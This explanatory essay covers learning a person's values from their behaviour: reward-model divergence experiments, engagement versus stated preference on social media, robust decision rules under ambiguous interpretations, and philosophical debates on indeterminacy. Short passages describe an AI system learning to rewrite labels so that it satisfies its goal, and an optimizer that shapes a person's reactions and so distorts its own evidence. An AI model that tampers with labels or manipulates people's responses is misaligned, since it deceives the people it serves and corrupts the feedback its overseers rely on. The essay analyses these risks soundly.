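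In one task, McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run. A policy controlled the robot, the rater compared clips of it moving, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The policy then trained on the learned reward and produced new clips, and the cycle repeated. Researchers usually judge such a system by how well the robot runs under this policy at the end of training. McKinney and colleagues also froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

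They varied how much the original policy practised between comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each. More practice made the original policy better at running, but new policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse.

McKinney and colleagues think this happened because the original policy soon stopped making bad mistakes. As training continued, most of the clips showed good running, and few showed the robot progressing from clumsy movement. The learned reward could then distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it was a poor guide for a new policy that started by moving at random. The original policy no longer needed that guidance by the time it was trained on the final reward function.

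They found a related problem in a small grid with two rooms, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the rater saw few clips of the outer room, and the reward model sometimes assigned high rewards to places in the outer room by accident. Some new policies did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. Averaging five reward models solved the problem, because accidental high rewards in one were usually absent from the others. The original policies had performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so watching them wouldn't have revealed the difference.

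In both tasks, the learned reward and the true one supported similar behaviour in the situations the original policy usually visited, but not elsewhere. The experiments therefore show that divergence can occur without a confused person or a mixture of people. Clips of the other situations would have supplied the missing evidence, so divergence may be avoidable. The tasks were very simple, and the effect of extra practice did not appear in the grid, so we can't assume the effect is common in larger systems.

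### Does a long visit mean a happy user?

Social media companies constantly interpret their users' behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone takes the bowl away. A host who wants to do what's best for the guest can't tell from the bowl alone whether to refill it.

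Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, such as a post or video, the impulsive part may simply move on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether to stay. An item gives the reflective part some value until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Each item also uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. Let v be the average value of an item that the user still wants, q the chance after each item that the user wants another, and p the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. If the user visits at all, the average number of items they see is

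1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the value of the visit to the reflective part is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the items they see past the point where they would rather have left.

We can use these formulas to construct two readings of the same user. On the *interest reading*, the user has no impulses, wants ten items on average, and values each at 2. On the *impulse reading*, the user wants only one item, worth 11, but then sees another nine on average before managing to leave. W is 1 on both.

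| | Interest reading | Impulse reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing after each item | 90% | 90% |
| Average number of items | 10 | 10 |
| Value of a visit | 10 | 1 |
| Value if the visit ends after one item | 1 | 10 |
| Value if new content raises the average to 11 items | 11 | 0 |

The two readings predict the same chance of every possible visit length, so recording more visits wouldn't show which is right. But a platform that wanted to help the user should end the visit after one item if the impulse reading is right, and leave the user alone if the interest reading is right. In the last row, the new content is assumed to strengthen the user's interest under the interest reading and the user's impulse under the impulse reading. Either way, the platform would see longer visits and might conclude that the user was happier.

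Going beyond 11 items could reveal the difference. On the impulse reading, any further increase makes the value of a visit negative, so the reflective part of the user decides not to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why someone might spend hours on a platform and then suddenly delete their account. They also prove that if a platform can change only the strength of the impulse, the content that maximizes visit length leaves the user with no benefit from visiting. The platform in their model is meant to help users, but it harms them because it treats longer visits as better ones.

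The model treats the reflective part's values as what the user really wants. That seems right for someone who hopes the host will take the chips away, but it is an assumption that we can't confirm by watching them eat chips. Someone else might think their reflective part worries too much and their impulses are a better guide to what they enjoy.

### What did Twitter users say they wanted?

In February 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, retweet or linger. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that this system would have shown each of 806 users that month, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets mixed together in random order and asked whether the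 user wanted to see tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. But people rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a much smaller difference than we would expect if time spent showed what they wanted. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

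The differences in what people said they wanted were small, and the overall difference favoured Twitter's ranking. The audit is therefore better evidence that engagement is a weak guide to stated preferences than that the two are opposed. The conflict was clearest for political tweets. Someone who replies to an infuriating tweet may want more arguments, which would make their survey answer misleading, or may have replied in a lapse of self-control.

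The researchers also reordered the tweets shown to each user, putting the ones the user said they wanted first, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's. But the drop in partisan content came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side. The timeline also contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards their opponents. A user who thinks they ought to hear from people they disagree with might regard some of their own survey answers as lapses too.

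People in the audit rated tweets from their own timelines, so nobody had to judge what someone else should see. But the results are averages, and an average difference of 0.06 could combine people who loved Twitter's choices with people who hated them. Each person rated only about 20 tweets, which isn't much evidence about any individual. Milli and colleagues also measured each timeline only once, so they couldn't tell whether people who received the tweets they asked for would still want them a month later.

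## What can an optimizer do when several interpretations remain?

A platform has to show its users something, even if nobody can yet tell whether a long visit comes from interest or impulse. An optimizer in this position can look for a plan that is acceptable whichever interpretation is right, or use something other than past behaviour to rule out some interpretations.

### Preparing for the worst

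A worst-case rule scores each plan by its value under the interpretation where it does worst, then selects the plan with the highest score. Suppose an optimizer can fix the coin but doesn't know which side the person values. Leaving the coin alone is worth 1 on average under either interpretation, while fixing it on one side is worth 0 if the person values the other. An optimizer following the rule therefore leaves the coin alone, and the person gets 1 less on average than if it had known their side.

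The rule doesn't help when the remaining interpretations include a reward function and its exact negative, because no plan can guarantee more than 0 on both. Given the enjoyment reading and its reversal, the rule selects the groggy morning. The optimizer has to exclude the reversal before it can do better.

Worst-case rules also depend on comparing scores between interpretations. Coffee is worth 4 on the enjoyment reading and 2 on the craving reading, while withdrawal is worth 3 on both, so the rule picks withdrawal. Adding 5 to every score on the craving reading keeps withdrawal ahead of coffee on that reading, 8 to 7. But the lowest scores are now 4 for coffee and 3 for withdrawal, so the rule picks coffee.

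An optimizer can avoid this by minimizing the worst regret, since adding a constant to all of an interpretation's scores doesn't change regret. Coffee and withdrawal then tie, because each risks a regret of 1. But if we multiply the craving reading's scores by 10, coffee risks a regret of 10 and withdrawal still risks 1. Davidson's point that the choice of scale doesn't matter holds for an optimizer with one interpretation, but if it has several, someone must put them on a common scale before it can compare them.

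### Robust choice with partly known rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the worst-case rule into a general method. They start with feedback about a person's values, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and consider the set F of all reward functions that fit it. For each reward function r and each thing x the optimizer could do, a loss L(r, x) measures how badly x would turn out if r were the true reward. If the task is planning in a new environment, the loss is regret. The method picks the x that minimizes

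max over r in F of L(r, x)

By contrast, the condition from Skalse and colleagues treats feedback as safe only if every reward function that fits it leads to the same answer. One exception violates the condition, even when some option is nearly the best under every function. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action A and 0 for action B, while another gives 0.99 for A and 1 for B. The best action depends on which function is right, but choosing A loses at most 0.01 either way.

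The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If this loss is too large, the optimizer needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

The robust choice can be an action that no remaining interpretation singles out as best. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, one reward function scores three actions 1, 0 and 0.5, and another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5. The robust choice is the third action, which scores 0.5 less than the best action under either function. No mixture of the two functions makes it the only best action. The coin example has the same structure, and leaving the coin alone is the third action. So an optimizer that first settles on one interpretation and then maximizes will have no reason to leave the coin alone.

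The worst case also depends on how loss is defined. Lazzati and Metelli point out that some existing imitation methods already minimize a worst-case loss, measured by how far the optimizer falls short of the person's own performance. An exact copy of the person never falls short, whatever the person values, so this guarantee holds even for reversed interpretations. But the person may be making mistakes, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that the optimizer avoids them.

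Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task than planning. It estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest preference m and the largest preference M that fit the feedback, then reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2. This minimizes the worst possible error, which is (M − m)/2. They prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy, assuming that some reward function satisfies all the feedback constraints by some margin.

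One experiment used a simulated driver who values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how strongly the driver prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39, but preferences from −0.62 to 1.02 fit the one demonstration and five comparisons it received. It reported the midpoint, 0.2, which limited the worst possible error to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have raised the worst possible error to as much as 1.64.

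The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the range includes negative numbers, so the feedback didn't establish which policy the driver preferred. An optimizer that had to choose between them would have had no guarantee of choosing the better one. The experiment illustrates the method on a problem small enough to draw, and we can learn little from it about how wide the range would be for a real person.

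### Acting only where choices agree

Welfare economics offers a different kind of caution for cases where people choose differently in different circumstances. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They don't try to work out what the person really wants. In their view, choices deserve respect in themselves, whether or not they reflect something deeper.

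Suppose someone will pay up to $10 for a box of chocolates after seeing a low number, and up to $20 after seeing a high one. At $5 they buy whichever number they saw, so the rule ranks buying above keeping the money. At $25 they never buy, so it ranks keeping the money higher. At $15 their choice depends on the number, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. The range of prices where this happens, here $10 to $20, is narrower when the number has less effect on what they will pay.

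The rule never ranks something the person chose, in circumstances that count, below another option they had. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks any pair of options that theirs leaves unranked. They also prove that an optimizer following the rule can't make a series of improvements that ends where it began. If the person chooses consistently in each circumstance, and any set of options can come up in any circumstance, the rule is equivalent to requiring unanimity among "selves", one for each circumstance.

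The rule can allow more than one option even when the person's choice from the set is clear. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule allows that taking nothing may be best, because the person chose it, and that strawberry may be best, because the person chose it over each alternative when the decision was less overwhelming.

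Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the rule to 102 students choosing between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. About half of the students and all of the shoppers made inconsistent choices. For those who did, the rule left an average of 1.32 options per set in the experiment and 1.31 in the grocery data, where the sets were larger. An earlier version of the paper reported that the rule gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice, but does for most patterns that people actually show.

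That is encouraging for someone whose choices conflict only occasionally. But these figures measure conflict between choices, and interpretations can conflict even when choices are consistent. The coffee drinker always chooses coffee over withdrawal, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks coffee higher. The craving reading predicts the same choices but ranks withdrawal higher.

An optimizer could instead require unanimity among interpretations. The enjoyment and craving readings both rank coffee and withdrawal above a groggy morning, but they differ on which of the two is better. Adding the reversal of the enjoyment reading removes the agreement, since it reverses every ranking. In the coin example, both readings rank a fair toss above the sure 0.8, but they differ on whether fixing heads is better than a fair toss. Unanimity needs no common scale, but it needs a default for when the interpretations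 differ. Making "do nothing" the default favours the status quo.

### Averaging over interpretations

An optimizer can always choose an action by averaging. It assigns each interpretation a probability and picks the action with the highest average value. If it thinks the heads reading is 60% likely, fixing heads has an average value of 1.2 and a fair toss has an average value of 1, so it fixes heads. Even at 51% it would fix heads, accepting a 49% chance of leaving the person with nothing to gain 0.02 on average.

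Evidence changes the probabilities of two interpretations A and B according to Bayes' rule:

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = P(A) / P(B) × P(e | A) / P(e | B)

The last fraction compares how strongly each interpretation predicted the evidence e. For the heads and tails readings, a single choice about a two-headed coin can change the odds by a factor of about 50, so the starting odds soon stop mattering.

Fully predictively equivalent interpretations assign the same probability to anything the person could do. Their likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and observing the person never changes the odds between the enjoyment and craving readings. Withdrawal has the higher average value whenever the craving reading is more than 50% likely. A helper who starts at 40% will buy coffee and one who starts at 60% will arrange withdrawal, and they will still disagree after watching the same person for the rest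 of that person's life. A brain scan could change the odds, but only for a helper who already has a view about which brain states go with which values.

The starting probabilities, or prior, therefore determine the result, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that a preference for simple explanations won't produce a suitable prior. A prior does let the optimizer practically ignore the reversed interpretation by giving it a tiny probability, which a worst-case rule can't do. Lazzati and Metelli trace averaging in this field to work by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007. Later work by Daniel Brown and colleagues generalizes averaging with measures of risk, so that an optimizer can give bad outcomes extra weight, but this still requires probabilities for the reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli say they use the worst case because they don't have those probabilities, only a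 set of reward functions that contains the true one.

Averages also depend on scale. Multiplying the craving reading's scores by 10 lowers the threshold for withdrawal from 50% to about 9%. The table compares the rules, using a 60% probability for the heads and enjoyment readings when averaging.

| Rule | Coin | Coffee drinker, enjoyment or craving | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
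| Highest guaranteed value | Leave it alone | Withdrawal | A common scale, including its zero |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Leave it alone | Pick coffee or withdrawal by a coin flip | A common unit |
| Unanimity among readings | Anything except the sure 0.8 | Anything except the groggy morning | A default |
| Highest average | Fix heads | Coffee | Probabilities and a common unit |

### Asking the person

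The optimizer could ask which side of the coin the person wants. This takes little effort, and because the heads and tails interpretations predict different answers, an honest answer shows which one is correct. Asking works equally well for many new situations that the person can understand and has an opinion about.

Asking the person whether they drink coffee from enjoyment or craving doesn't settle the question by itself, because answers are behaviour too, and both readings can be made to predict the same answers. Suppose the coffee drinker says "I wish I could stop". That counts against the enjoyment reading, but we could keep that reading by assuming the person is saying what they think sounds responsible. An answer favours one reading only if we assume something about when people know and report what they want. That assumption is often a good one, but we don't get it from the answers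 themselves.

The person might also have views about how to settle such questions. Someone could say, "Don't go by what I say before breakfast. Go by what I choose after a month without coffee." Steiner hoped that such preferences could guide the choice between interpretations, and they can help where ordinary evidence can't. Suppose that on both the enjoyment and craving readings, the person has this wish and cares more about it than about the coffee. Then an optimizer can arrange the month and follow the person's choice, because the person would want that on either reading, although the result won't show which reading is right.

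This works only if the remaining interpretations agree about the wish. The reversed interpretation reverses every preference, including the wish, so under it the person wants anything except what they asked for. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong also mentions two procedures that differ in order. One works out a person's ordinary values first, then fits them to the person's preferences about their own values. The other starts with those higher-level preferences and adjusts the ordinary values to match. Armstrong doesn't know which is better, and the two could give different results for someone who loves coffee but wishes they didn't.

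### Who chooses the assumptions?

Assumptions about which choices are mistakes can rule out interpretations that no behaviour could rule out. For example, assuming that cravings don't count favours withdrawal, while assuming that people are never wrong about what they enjoy at breakfast favours coffee.

Stronger assumptions can also make an optimizer look more reliable than it is. Lazzati and Metelli consider a driver who is trying to demonstrate safe driving. We could assume that the driver drives as safely as possible, or only close to it. Fewer reward functions fit the stricter assumption, so the worst-case loss calculated over them can only stay the same or fall. But if the driver sometimes takes a corner too fast, the true reward function may not be among them, and the actual loss could exceed the calculated worst case. Lazzati and Metelli accept strict assumptions that seem realistic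 enough, which leaves whoever builds the system to judge whether they are.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule also leaves room for judgment, because an analyst decides which circumstances count. Suppose someone prefers salad when ordering a day ahead and cake when the trolley arrives. One analyst might exclude the choice at the trolley as a lapse of self-control. Another might exclude the earlier choice, arguing that people appreciate cake properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't resolve such disputes. They would count both choices unless someone gives an explicit and preferably objective reason to drop one.

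Armstrong's own proposal concerns situations where old concepts stop fitting. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes an AI system that learns to produce pictures of happy people. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". Later the system learns to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on an unhappy face. The two features that defined its goal no longer always occur together. Armstrong calls extending a concept to such situations *concept extrapolation*. The system should detect the change and generate several candidates for what its goal now means, such as one based on faces and one based on words.

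For the coffee drinker, the possibility of withdrawal is such a break. It leaves two candidate interpretations, one in which the drinker values coffee and another in which they value being alert.

A system that can generate candidate interpretations still has to choose between them. Armstrong says that even the number of candidates in the faces example reflects a human judgment about which features matter. In a simpler test, each picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to sort the pictures. If the system then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately, but it can't learn from those pictures which digit the label was supposed to describe.

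To choose among the remaining interpretations, Armstrong suggests human feedback, feedback idealized in ways people would accept, or rules against goals that the system could satisfy by tampering with labels. Each option leaves the decision to the people who give the feedback, define "idealized", or write the rules. Armstrong also expects some concepts to have more than one natural successor, as "temperature" now refers both to a quantity in physics and to how hot something feels.

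Armstrong is hopeful partly because people have extended moral ideas before, as when the claim that "all men are created equal" eventually supported votes for women. This is a good example of a concept surviving a change its authors didn't intend, but it is weaker evidence that we can recognize a good extension in advance, because we judge this one using the values it produced. Armstrong thinks that how well concept extrapolation works is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

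### Staying close to what is familiar

An optimizer can also limit the damage from a wrong interpretation by changing less. Suppose it may move the coin's odds by at most five percentage points. If one side is worth 2 and the other 0, the person loses an average of 0.1 compared with a fair toss when the optimizer guesses the wrong side, instead of 1. The person gains only 0.1 when it guesses the right side, so the limit reduces the possible benefit as much as the possible harm. The limit protects the person only if the stakes are modest, and the optimizer can't infer the size of the stakes from choices about a fair coin.

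The visits example shows how hard it is to choose the limit. A limit of three visits a week rules out a fourth, which would be better than three on both the sociable and private readings. A limit of eight is safe in that eight visits are still slightly better than three on the private reading, by 2.88 to 2.73, while nine are worse than three. An optimizer that has only the sociable reading would have to guess the limit, just as the early-stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues needs a limit on the angle, and behaviour can't provide that limit.

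When familiar conditions may be the problem, keeping to them means choosing between interpretations. A cautious helper would go on buying coffee for the coffee drinker, who has never tried a morning without coffee after withdrawal has ended. This is the best the helper can do if the enjoyment reading is right, but if the craving reading is right, it leaves the person worse off by 1 every morning that the helper remains cautious.

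## Do the philosophical verdicts hold once someone acts on an interpretation?

A follower of Davidson could defend the helper who keeps buying coffee. If no fact settles whether the person drinks it from enjoyment or from craving, then no fact settles whether the person has lost anything, and the helper has made no mistake. Whether this defence is good depends on the purpose for which the choice of interpretation has to be harmless.

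### Harmless for what?

Choosing between two interpretations of a person is harmless for *prediction* if both lead us to expect the same behaviour, for *explanation* if both account for that behaviour equally well, and for *action* if we would treat the person equally well whichever one we acted on. Full predictive equivalence guarantees only that the choice is harmless for prediction.

In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2023) describes two people with nearly identical lives who make the same choices. Bob hates running and almost everything else, to varying degrees, while his double loves running and almost everything else. When running is the best option, both go for a run, Bob because it is the least bad option and his double because it is the most delightful. Their desires differ in strength by a constant, so both rank the options in the same order.

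If we interpret Bob as we would the double, our predictions will be right, but we will mistake a miserable person for a cheerful one. We could still choose Bob's exercise for him as well as before, but the mistake would matter if we had one place on a treatment programme and had to decide who needed it more.

| Two readings | Same predictions? | Equally good explanations? | Same advice to an optimizer? |
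|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's two scales | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it weighs one person's wishes against another's |
| Bob and the double | Yes | Not if feelings are part of what we want to explain | Yes for one person's choices, no for sharing help between people |
| Heads and tails | Only for a fair coin | No, since more evidence would show that one is false | Only if it can't influence the coin |
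| Enjoyment and craving | Yes | Only if no further fact favours one | Not once withdrawal is possible |

Philosophers who accepted some indeterminacy were mostly thinking about prediction and explanation. Lewis held that our concepts of belief and desire come from folk psychology, the everyday theory we use to make sense of each other. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) calls this theory "an instrument of explanation and prediction for everyday use" and explains that Lewis didn't expect it to give definite answers about strange cases. Lewis thought it wasn't worth solving such problems in advance "when most of them will never arise".

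That attitude is sensible for people who only talk to one another. But an optimizer searches for the option with the highest score, which may be far outside ordinary life, like the twenty visits a week recommended under the sociable reading. It can therefore create the strange cases that Lewis expected never to arise.

### Would the person's reactions settle it?

Suppose an optimizer follows the heads reading, fixes the coin to land heads, and hears the person groan. It now has good evidence for the tails reading. A defender of Davidson can say that the optimizer had lacked evidence, so this was never a case of indeterminacy, and that Davidson didn't claim that acting on too little evidence is harmless.

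This reply works whenever a new environment would separate the readings. For example, someone who finds company exhausting will start making excuses well before the twentieth visit. Such cases count against hasty optimizers but not against Davidson. They also give an optimizer a reason to test its interpretation on something small and repeatable, such as a coin flip, because some reactions come too late to undo what caused them, as with a first dose of heroin.

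The reply doesn't work for the employee choosing between the city and village bonuses. Both readings predict the same choices about every bonus, even after the employee gets news about the posting. If the employee ends up in the village and is delighted with the $9,000, that may suggest that money is worth more there, but only if we assume something about how delight relates to value. The employee never gets to choose between having the money in the village and having it in the city. The enjoyment and craving readings are even harder to tell apart, since we can make them predict the same reaction to anything.

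An optimizer can also weaken the evidence by influencing how the person reacts. Suppose that, without this influence, the person would have a 90% chance of cheering when the coin lands heads if the heads reading is right, and a 10% chance if the tails reading is right. A single cheer then multiplies the odds of the heads reading by 9. But if the optimizer has spent a month praising heads, those chances might be 95% and 85%, and a cheer multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. An optimizer that doesn't allow for its own influence will treat the cheer as much stronger evidence than it is.

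Perhaps we could look for evidence inside the person instead. David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Lewis's interpreter may use internal mechanisms as well as behaviour, whereas Davidson's may use only behaviour. Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* (2012) that Davidson restricted the evidence because he thought meaning is essentially public, so the evidence available to an interpreter determines all the facts about meaning. Davidson therefore treats two interpretations that fit all this evidence as equally correct.

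Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, two of Davidson's main commentators, found no persuasive argument for this assumption. They also object that people usually know what they think without observing their own behaviour. If so, when two interpretations fit someone's behaviour equally well, one could still be right and the other wrong. Gross replies that this begs the question. People may know their own minds without using an interpreter's evidence, but it doesn't follow that they know anything an interpreter with all the evidence would get wrong. Gross thinks a better challenge comes from evidence in psycholinguistics and neuroscience that neither the speaker nor an ordinary interpreter can observe.

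Evidence from the brain could therefore help an optimizer choose between interpretations, but it wouldn't support Davidson's view. If a brain scan can show that the coffee drinker has a craving, anyone who concluded that they drink coffee for enjoyment was mistaken, even though that interpretation predicted everything they did.

### How much does charity rule out?

Davidson would have rejected the reversed reading of the coffee drinker, because charity requires an interpreter to find people largely rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Donald Davidson* explains that this is a condition of interpretation, not a guess about how clever the person is or a gesture of goodwill, because there is nothing to interpret if we can't find enough consistency in someone's behaviour.

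Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers all the interpretations that fit a person's behaviour, so it doesn't refute Davidson, who also requires interpretations to be charitable. In a 1986 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis had already accepted a similar point. He says that principles of fit, which connect a person's attitudes to their evidence and behaviour, leave the content of those attitudes underdetermined "very badly". Lewis therefore added *principles of humanity*, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. These principles count against attributing a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for instance, because such a craving would make no sense to us.

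Principles like these are examples of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann said we need. Theorems about rational preference can't replace them. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that anyone who uses existing theorems of this kind to defend radical interpretation has three options, and that none of them makes radical interpretation possible.

Requiring that a person be rational and have true beliefs doesn't exclude every absurd reading. On the greedy reading, the coffee drinker wants only to do exactly what they do, so they are perfectly rational and needn't have any false beliefs. To reject this reading, we have to say something about what people can sensibly want, as Lewis did.

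Charity also fails to settle some disagreements between sensible readings. Supporting either of two football teams is equally reasonable, so charity gives no reason to prefer the heads reading or the tails reading. In the posting example, charity might favour the even-odds reading if the company sends half its employees to each place, because the employee's beliefs would then be accurate. But if we don't know the company's record, an employee who expects the city and finds money more useful in the village seems reasonable too.

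In the coffee example, which reading is more charitable depends on how we count mistakes. Suppose that in one year the person drinks 365 cups and says "I wish I could stop" twelve times. On the enjoyment reading, the twelve remarks are mistaken or insincere. On the craving reading, the remarks are true, but all 365 cups are mistakes. If we count each mistake separately, the enjoyment reading is more charitable. But a single craving explains all 365 cups, so we could also count them as one mistake. Davidson's interpreter may attribute errors when that makes better sense of the person. This is good advice, but we can't use it to decide how to count the errors.

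Williams defends a more demanding kind of charity, which favours the interpretation that gives the person the best reasons for what they believe and do. This could rule out some changes of scale. For example, Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and it would be unreasonable to prefer it as strongly as sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death.

But this version seems to give the wrong answer about Bob. Bob and the double have had similar lives and make the same choices, so they seem to have the same reasons. The most charitable interpretation would then give them the same desires, although one of them is miserable. Williams solves this by counting pleasant and unpleasant feelings among the facts that an interpretation must make sense of.

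An optimizer that relies on charity could make a similar mistake about anyone with unusual values. Where their behaviour fits several interpretations, it would attribute to them the desires that its designers find reasonable. In a conversation, a person can correct us when we make this mistake, but an optimizer may act before they get the chance. If its interpretation explains away their protests, it may not treat them as corrections.

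### Can an optimizer pursue only what the readings share?

Davidson thought that what is real about meaning is the structure that competing interpretations share. In *Measuring the Mental*, Rogonyan (2016) defends this view by pointing out that something stays the same when we switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since otherwise there would be nothing to measure.

We could apply the same idea to desires. In a version Williams mentions, a person has a desire of a certain strength only if all correct interpretations agree that they do. If the interpretations disagree, it is indeterminate whether they do. Byrne similarly suggests that an ideal interpreter who found a belief indeterminate would report it as indeterminate. Such an interpreter would tell a helper that the coffee drinker prefers coffee to a groggy morning, but that it is indeterminate whether they prefer coffee to being alert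 after withdrawal.

One way to defend Davidson is to require that an optimizer act only on preferences that every admissible interpretation supports. This is more cautious than saying that any admissible interpretation will do, but the interpretations may not agree on enough to guide the optimizer.

How much the readings have in common depends on how many of them charity has already excluded. In the earlier choice between a middling world and a device that produces either the best world or the worst, the readings differed in a constant c, which sets how much optimism they attribute to the person. The table shows what happens if charity restricts c.

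| Charity restricts c to | All readings favour the device if the chance of the best world is | All readings oppose it if that chance is |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 | above 60% | below 40% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | above 75% | below 25% |
| No further restriction | 100% | 0% |

Tightly restricting the allowed interpretations often gives the optimizer clear guidance, but without any restriction, the interpretations agree only when the outcome is certain and no optimizer is needed to weigh the risks.

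Sometimes the readings don't agree on the information an optimizer needs. In the posting example, the two readings agree only on the product of each posting's probability and the value of money there. That product is enough to predict every bet the employee makes, but an optimizer that keeps the employee's desires and uses its own beliefs needs the probability and the value separately.

Rogonyan cites John Collins's related point that, on Davidson's view, it can even be indeterminate whether an indeterminacy concerns someone's beliefs, their desires, the meaning of their words, or all three. This may not matter when an interpreter uses all three together, but it matters when an optimizer keeps some and replaces others.

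Rogonyan also discusses the philosopher Tim Crane's objection that believing there is no beer here and wanting some beer are different states of mind, whereas 2.2 pounds and 1 kilogram are the same weight. Rogonyan replies that Crane has described two states, while Davidson's comparison is about two descriptions of one state. This is a good reply to Crane, but it can't settle the coffee example, where people disagree about whether enjoying coffee and craving it are different states. Even if the two readings describe a single state, a helper still has to decide what to do about it, and that decision may depend on which reading the helper uses, whereas the decision to turn on the heating doesn't depend on whether the temperature is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

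### If there is no fact, can any choice be wrong?

Suppose charity leaves only the enjoyment and craving readings, and no fact favours either. A defender of Davidson might say the helper may then act on either reading, because neither choice can be an error. Philosophers have studied such decisions, though usually with examples about personal identity.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines that someone called Alpha is about to enter a machine that scrambles people's minds and bodies. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is the same person as Alpha. Alpha cares only about Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a deal that would make Omega rich later if Alpha gives up the money for a party now.

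| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the deal | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse it | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, accepting would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so Alpha should accept. But Alpha isn't unsure about a hidden fact, so we can't simply use a probability. A rule called Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one way of settling the question, so Alpha may either accept or refuse. The philosopher Isaac Levi added the further step of picking the permitted option with the best worst case. Alpha would then refuse, because the worst case is −90 for refusing and −100 for accepting.

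For the coffee drinker, Caprice permits both coffee and withdrawal but forbids the groggy morning. That seems to support the defender of Davidson. But Caprice also allows someone to favour the same interpretation every time, for any reason. A social media company could always choose the interest reading of its users because longer visits bring in more advertising. Williams proposes a stricter rule, Randomize, under which the agent picks an option at random, with a probability equal to the share of ways of settling the question that favour that option. This would stop the company from always choosing the profitable reading but leave each user's treatment to chance.

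In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams considers cases where someone else bears the burden. Suppose Alpha will receive some benefits and must choose whether Omega or Beta does forced labour in return. Beta is definitely a different person from both Alpha and Omega, and Omega would have to work twice as hard and twice as long as Beta. If Alpha is Omega, Omega should do the labour, because then the person who works also benefits. If not, Beta should do it, because Beta would suffer less.

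Williams distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act is *strongly* permitted if it is morally acceptable and *weakly* permitted if it isn't definitely wrong. In this case, it is indeterminate whether either choice is strongly permitted, but both are weakly permitted, so nobody can condemn either without taking a side on a question that has no answer.

Because no fact settles which reading of the coffee drinker is correct, no one can criticize the helper on neutral grounds, but this doesn't show that the helper acted acceptably. Williams argues that choosing one way of settling a question commits us to settling it the same way later. A helper who arranges withdrawal in January and fills the house with coffee again in February can't defend both decisions. The first was a mistake on the enjoyment reading, and the second was a mistake on the craving reading.

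These cases also differ from ties. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it the better choice. Suppose the helper finds slightly nicer beans, which add 0.1 to the value of coffee on both readings. Coffee is now worth 4.1 on the enjoyment reading and 2.1 on the craving reading, while withdrawal is still worth 3 on both. The readings still disagree about which option is better, so we can't treat the options as equally good.

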